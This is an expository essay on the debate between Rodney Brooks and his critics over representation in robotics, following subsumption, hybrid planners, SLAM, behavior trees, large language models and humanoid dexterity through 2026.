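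Kirsh placed the intermediate results of vision, such as edges and depth maps, between simple signals and concepts. These results contain explicit information about the scene, but only the visual system can use it. He complained that Brooks phrased his arguments against concepts so broadly that they seemed to rule out these results too. Brooks was less strict in practice, since Herbert produced a depth image every second.

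By these definitions, Toto had representations without concepts. The module for a corridor could become active and pass on a signal, but nothing in the network could combine the corridor with a property or a time to form a thought such as "this corridor will be crowded at noon". So Toto supports Kirsh's view that the question of concepts mattered more than the dispute over the word "representation".

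Kirsh accepted that perception alone can achieve more than most AI researchers had assumed. He gave the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where the player has to look carefully, but whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the gap, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. The player can even try a piece and learn from the misfit which feature to look for. Kirsh called such activity situation-determined, meaning that the scene contains enough information to settle what to do without reasoning about later consequences.

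Much of human life is different. Someone making tea for guests has to know how many people are coming and provide enough water, cups and biscuits. Arranging the tray means considering which items are still to be placed and whether the stack will survive the walk to the parlor. Simple control systems could pour and stir once everything is laid out, but nothing visible in the kitchen determines how many cups are needed.

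Advice presents a similar difficulty. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs expects to see a person on crutches, and can recognize the friend from a distance. The sentence has changed how they will interpret a later scene. It is unclear where such a sentence would enter a network of modules tuned to particular sensor patterns. Advice also tends to describe the world from no particular viewpoint, whereas the robots' signals describe what is ahead of the robot or to its left.

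Dealing with other agents adds a further difficulty. To choose a move against an opponent, a player has to consider how the opponent would interpret each possible move, including moves the player never makes, and the player cannot sense those interpretations.

Kirsh also argued that concepts and intermediate representations make perception, learning and control more economical:

- **Perception.** A robot that retraces its steps sees everything from the other side, so a stored snapshot will not match. It needs a record that does not depend on the viewpoint.
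- **Learning.** A robot that grasps soda cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circle gains nothing that helps with a coffee cup. A more abstract description of shape would show what the two have in common.
- **Control.** A household robot has to balance taste, diet, appearance and hunger when it makes a snack, and a fixed ranking of drives cannot do that. When its usual method fails, it also needs some understanding of why the method works, as a radio repairman does when the standard fixes have no effect.

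These arguments are about how fast the number of cases grows. Kirsh conceded that finite state machines could deal with simple futures, and that a huge lookup table might, in principle, pair every object with a grasp. But a designer who built a dedicated module for every combination of 20 objects and 20 circumstances would need 400 of them, whereas 40 symbols that combine freely would cover the same combinations. Kirsh added that a designer who wrote out all the cases would be using concepts to do it, and would merely have hidden them.

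Kirsh's argument about perception is his weakest. Toto had no viewpoint-free picture of the places it had visited, but it could return to them by combining landmark types with their order and its own rough position. Kirsh also invented the red streak; Herbert found cans by laser, though a detector for can shapes would have had the same trouble with cups. The tea example is much harder to answer because the information the robot lacks is not in the room.

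Kirsh was more cautious about speed. He took Brooks to be claiming that recalling concepts and reasoning with them is too slow for most actions, and admitted that nobody could settle this without knowing how long recall takes in a given creature. He offered speech as a counterexample. People choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds, and this must involve concepts somehow, so using concepts cannot always be slow.

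### What Brooks had conceded

Brooks had anticipated the point about signals in *Intelligence Without Representation*, where he wrote that an extremist might call the numbers on the robots' wires implicit representations. He declined to do so because a number on a wire had no meaning apart from the states of the modules at either end. He and Kirsh differed on this point mainly over terminology.

He also insisted that he had never ruled out every kind of representation. A later history of the debate, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his 1991 response to critics, in which he said he rejected the traditional schemes of symbolic AI and explicit representations of goals, but that a robot could contain partial models of the world. Toto's map is consistent with that position. The 1987 paper had left open how complex behavior could become without central representations,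 and whether networks of this kind could learn.

Given those concessions, Brooks and Kirsh disagree mainly about how much of human activity needs concepts. Kirsh attributed to Brooks the view that 97 percent of it does not, and replied that the figure depends on how one counts abilities. Counting by time favors Brooks, because people spend much of the day walking, reaching and avoiding obstacles. Kirsh's case is stronger if one counts the different things people can do, since language and teaching have added so many. The philosopher Andy Clark, quoted in the same history, later used the term "representation-hungry" for the tasks that favor Kirsh, which concern things that are distant, abstract or nonexistent.

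Brooks's continued rejection of explicit goals is hard to reconcile with his own group's work. When someone pressed Toto's buttons, one module in the network became the destination, and the robot traveled until it got there. That module's state stood for a place the robot had not yet reached, which seems to be an explicit goal.

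## "Elephants Don't Play Chess" and the evidence since

Toto used a map, so the dispute could no longer be about whether a robot may have representations. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the 1990 paper that describes Toto, Brooks contrasts two hypotheses about what connects representations to the world.

Under the symbol system hypothesis, as Brooks described it, perception supplies symbols and a central reasoner manipulates them regardless of what they stand for. The results make sense because a person watching the program knows what the symbols refer to. The physical grounding hypothesis holds that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world. Brooks took this to mean that the system must extract all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. He regarded both hypotheses as empirical claims that evidence would eventually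 settle.

### The arguments of 1990

Brooks repeated his point that the right symbols for a scene depend on the task, and described a program that followed moving objects by sight without using symbols. One routine tracked a blob in the camera image but often lost it. Another detected motion but gave many false signals, especially while the robot was moving. When one failed, the program switched to the other. The robot chased a trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a gray notebook on a gray carpet, although nothing in the program represented an identifiable object.

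Brooks also argued from the history of life. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago and humans 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that the hard part was developing the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce, and that language and reasoning were fairly easy to add after that.

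The dates support this argument less well than they seem to. About 84 percent of the time had passed before the first fish appeared, and for most of that period life was single-celled. Even counting from the first fish, sensing and moving have been evolving for about 220 times as long as humans have existed. But evolution has no goal, so the time it took to produce language is a poor measure of how hard language is to engineer.

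Brooks considered another reading of the dates, in which evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, so AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the earlier stages. He replied that symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a reasonable point about getting around a room, but it left open which approach would produce better reasoning.

The paper's title comes from Brooks's reply to critics who named tasks his approach could not do. He wrote that nobody faults a medical program for being unable to climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He admitted that he was claiming much more than the developers of a medical program would, since he believed he had found the foundation of intelligence. He asked for the same freedom to work in stages that symbolic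 AI researchers had. This is a good argument for letting the research continue, but it gives no reason to think his hypothesis is true.

### What Brooks left open

The first unsolved problem Brooks listed was how to get more than about a dozen behaviors to cooperate. The number of pairs that could conflict grows quickly, from 66 with 12 behaviors to 780 with 40. Herbert already had more than 40 behaviors and was unreliable. Brooks also did not know how to merge information from several sensors when a task requires it. He thought these two problems would determine whether his approach could scale up at all. To build larger systems in practice, he wanted to automate the design of behaviors and the connections between them.

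*Intelligence Without Reason*, from 1991, explained more fully how AI had reached this point. Brooks argued that the available computers had shaped researchers' ideas about thought. A conventional computer has a fast processor connected by a narrow channel to a large, passive memory, whereas a brain has a vast number of slow units that work in parallel. Brooks noted that in 1948 Alan Turing had considered giving a machine a body, but recommended games and code-breaking because they need little contact with the outside world. Brooks thought that later researchers had mistaken such concessions to technology for principles.

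The 1991 paper also defined two terms that Brooks still uses. A robot is situated if the world around it, rather than an abstract description, directly influences what it does. It is embodied if it has a body through which it experiences the world, so that its actions immediately affect what it senses.

### Agents without robots

Oren Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that researchers could study complete agents in real environments without building robots, because operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments there cost less and need less specialized skill. Etzioni's group at the University of Washington was building a "softbot", a software robot that worked in UNIX. The project led the group to study how an agent can plan with incomplete information and alternate between planning and acting.

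Etzioni called the problems that software agents avoid "thorny but peripheral". That assumes the point in dispute, because Brooks thought perception and movement were the hard part of intelligence. In an operating system, a file already has a name, so the agent never has to pick it out of a camera image. A softbot therefore cannot show how a robot should connect symbols to things. But Etzioni's proposal has held up well as a forecast of where useful agents would appear. Even Brooks, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, credited AI coding assistants with real progress over the previous year.

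### Why planning came back

Roboticists had more practical complaints. Gat wrote that subsumption seemed to have reached a "capability ceiling" with Herbert, and quoted Hartley's diagnosis that it was not modular enough. Upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force a redesign of the whole controller. Brooks had promised that engineers could finish a layer and leave it alone, but Hartley's experience suggests that this worked only while the lower layers never needed changing.

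Tooth collected cups reliably, but nobody could give it a new task without rewriting its program. Around 1991, three groups working more or less independently arrived at similar solutions. Jonathan Connell, who had programmed Herbert, was one of the designers. Each group kept a fast reactive controller, put a slow planner at the top and added a sequencer between them. Gat explained the division by what each part has to store, and illustrated it with a robot called Alfred.

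| Part | What it stores | What it did on Alfred |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Little or nothing, and only briefly | Avoided obstacles and followed walls |
| Sequencer | Memories of the past | Kept track of turns made and doors tried |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Planned routes, and also matched turns to a map |

At a 1993 contest, the robot Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had a map but not its starting position. It followed a wall and recorded its turns until the sequence fitted only one place on the map, then searched the possible locations of the pot. It had no sensor to detect the pot, so someone had to tell it when the pot was near. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event. One person had written all the contest-specific code in three days.

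Alfred also stored its last known distance from a wall. If a sonar reading suddenly jumped far beyond that distance, the robot ignored it and kept its heading, but stopped after two meters without a valid reading. This was a practical way to handle walls that seem to vanish, which cause problems for a robot with no memory.

Brooks had rejected such combinations in 1991. He compared them to the horizon effect in chess programs, which miss trouble just beyond the number of moves they search. In his view, a reactive layer only postponed the point at which the planner's limits would show. Alfred's planner did depend on a small, mapped maze, where it could try every route. But Brooks's objection leaves out a benefit of the planner, which let Alfred take a new goal without a new program. Gat seems right that planning had proved insufficient for intelligent behavior but not unnecessary.

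### What reached products

The best-known product linked to this work is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, which Brooks co-founded. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), Brooks credited behavior-based robotics with more than 20 million robots in people's homes. The essay is good evidence that the approach influenced a mass-market product, but it does not describe the robots' software, so it does not show how much of subsumption's layering survived in the code. Fortune (2025) reported that iRobot was bankrupt by December 2025, but a bankruptcy is weak evidence about the quality of control software.

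Brooks also said that behavior trees descended from his work through other people's innovations. A behavior tree is a branching structure that a program checks repeatedly to decide which behavior to run. He estimated that two thirds of video games used them in 2018, as did drones and factory robots. He conceded that, unlike symbolic planners, behavior trees cannot replan from scratch.

The same essay describes a success for the approach Brooks had abandoned. Around the end of 1984, he and the French roboticist Raja Chatila separately realized that when a robot saw a landmark for the second time, it could correct its map by working back through everything it had observed in between and reducing the errors. Other researchers developed this into simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), which self-driving cars and drones now use. SLAM shows that robots can maintain a useful model of a messy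 world, which Brooks had doubted when he turned to subsumption. It does not vindicate Shakey's logic, because it uses geometry and statistics instead of symbolic descriptions.

His approach has held up better for walking. Brooks pointed to Cheetah 3, an MIT robot that climbed stairs without cameras because low-level behaviors detected missteps and quickly adjusted individual legs. Its designers expected to add vision for general guidance but keep these behaviors for fast corrections.

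### Language without a body

Large language models are the strongest evidence against the physical grounding hypothesis. They learn from enormous amounts of text, and the early ones had no sensors and no way to act physically. By November 2026 their successors were producing major mathematics. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed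 it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Brooks had already acknowledged the surprise in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He wrote that language models had none of the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need, and he called such advances "head spinning for most researchers, including me".

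In 2018 Brooks discussed a program that had correctly captioned a photograph of people playing Frisbee. He wrote that the program could not determine whether a person can eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old can play. Language models now answer such questions easily, and even models trained only on text could do so.

The models probably work partly because the people who wrote the text had bodies and had thrown Frisbees. A defender of the hypothesis could call this secondhand grounding, but Brooks required a system to get its knowledge from its own sensors. If text written by people is enough, then the facts that programmers typed into symbolic programs were grounded too, and his complaint against those programs is much weaker.

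Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case because a proof consists entirely of symbols, so the model never has to match a symbol to a noisy sensor reading. The Riemann proof is therefore little evidence of whether a similar system could tidy a kitchen. But Brooks's hypothesis set a requirement for all intelligence, including mathematical intelligence, and that general claim now looks false. The proof does not refute the narrower claim that a machine which acts physically needs representations fitted to its own sensors and motors.

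This doesn't vindicate classical symbolic AI either. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). Training adjusts the numbers so that tokens with similar uses end up close together in some respects. Brooks calls tokens "proto-symbols" because the model relies on how they compare with one another, whereas a classical program checks only whether two symbols are the same and combines them by rules that people wrote. Symbols are still used outside the network, since the models read and write text and Lean checks proofs by fixed rules. But the processing in between is done by a neural network, a method that Brooks's 1990 paper explicitly distinguished from his own.

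The models are also evidence against his argument from evolution. He expected reasoning to be fairly simple once a system could sense and move, but they learned to reason without doing either. His claim that sensing and moving are harder than reasoning has held up better, because robots still struggle with things that small children do easily.

### Hands and homes

Brooks's main argument in his 2025 essay is that robots will not learn to use their hands from video alone. Tesla and Figure were relying on recordings of people doing everyday tasks to train their humanoid robots. Brooks replied that earlier successes of machine learning had depended on carefully prepared data. Engineers had spent decades finding ways to record and transmit speech and images so that people could still understand them, but no comparable technology exists for touch.

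Touch matters a great deal to people. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles and takes about four times as long. She still succeeds, but she can also still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. The demonstration is strong evidence that touch improves speed and reliability, but it cannot show that a robot with good vision would fail without touch.

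Brooks also thought the robots were learning the wrong kind of thing. Most groups train a policy, which maps sensor readings at each moment to an action. He suspected that people handling objects instead follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go. The suggestion is striking because he had built robots that linked sensing to action without a plan, although he added that the plan might take the form of a finite state machine.

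Some results support learning from demonstrations. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who describes how people guide a robot through a 10- to 30-second task hundreds of times and then train a neural network to imitate them. Robots have learned to fold towels this way, even though a towel can crumple into countless shapes. Holson estimated their precision at 1 to 3 centimeters, which is good enough for towels but not for buttons. A group at MIT has also begun to collect touch data, using a robot hand that a person wears beside their own and controls with their fingers.

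In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks used his terms from 1991 to argue that current training treats robots as merely situated, like characters in a video game, and tries to eliminate the forces and inertia that come with having a body. He made an exception for suction grippers. Their soft cups adapt to an object by themselves, so a robot might learn to aim them from images alone.

In July 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He dismissed videos of humanoids in tidy, spacious rooms as "humanoid theater". He contrasted these humanoids with the 55 million cleaning robots that one of his companies had put into real homes, though a robot vacuum does not have to climb steps or pick up objects.

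Brooks has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Robust AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, and investors had asked him why he was not building humanoids. But people with the opposite interest were cautious too. In August 2026 the chief executive of a company known for backflipping robots said that robots were years away from a "ChatGPT moment", according to a headline on Fortune's *Home robots* page. In November, Black (2026) wrote in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that staged demonstrations usually involve a person with a remote control or a preprogrammed routine. Black also reported that Agility Robotics' latest robots charge faster and work longer between charges. None of this is a controlled test of what robots can learn, and it cannot support Brooks's further prediction that their hands will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036.

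### Subsumption with a model

AICON, a recent control method descended from subsumption, combines sensing with model-based prediction. Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Behavior Generation for the Real World*, a tutorial from November, and place it in the tradition that Brooks began. They accept his slogan that the world is its own best model, so the robot keeps checking its surroundings. They also accept the roboticist Matt Mason's reply that a robot should not sense what it can more easily predict.

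AICON keeps an estimate of each quantity that matters to the task, such as the position of a drawer, and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Equations link the estimates to one another and to the robot's possible actions. To choose an action, the program calculates how strongly a small movement would advance the goal through each chain of links, then follows the strongest chain.

Suppose a robot has to put a cube in a closed drawer. Moving the cube toward the drawer achieves little while the drawer is closed, so the strongest chain includes opening it. If someone pushes the drawer shut again, the estimates change and the robot goes back to opening it. Nobody has programmed the order of the steps or a recovery behavior. The group has used AICON to open drawers with a real robot.

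The method also avoids the first problem on Brooks's 1990 list, because it has no separate behaviors to combine. Designers instead have to supply the relationships between quantities, and AICON cannot use a relationship that is missing from its equations. It also does not simulate sequences of future actions, which saves computation and keeps prediction errors from building up, but the robot can miss a later difficulty that a planner would have detected.
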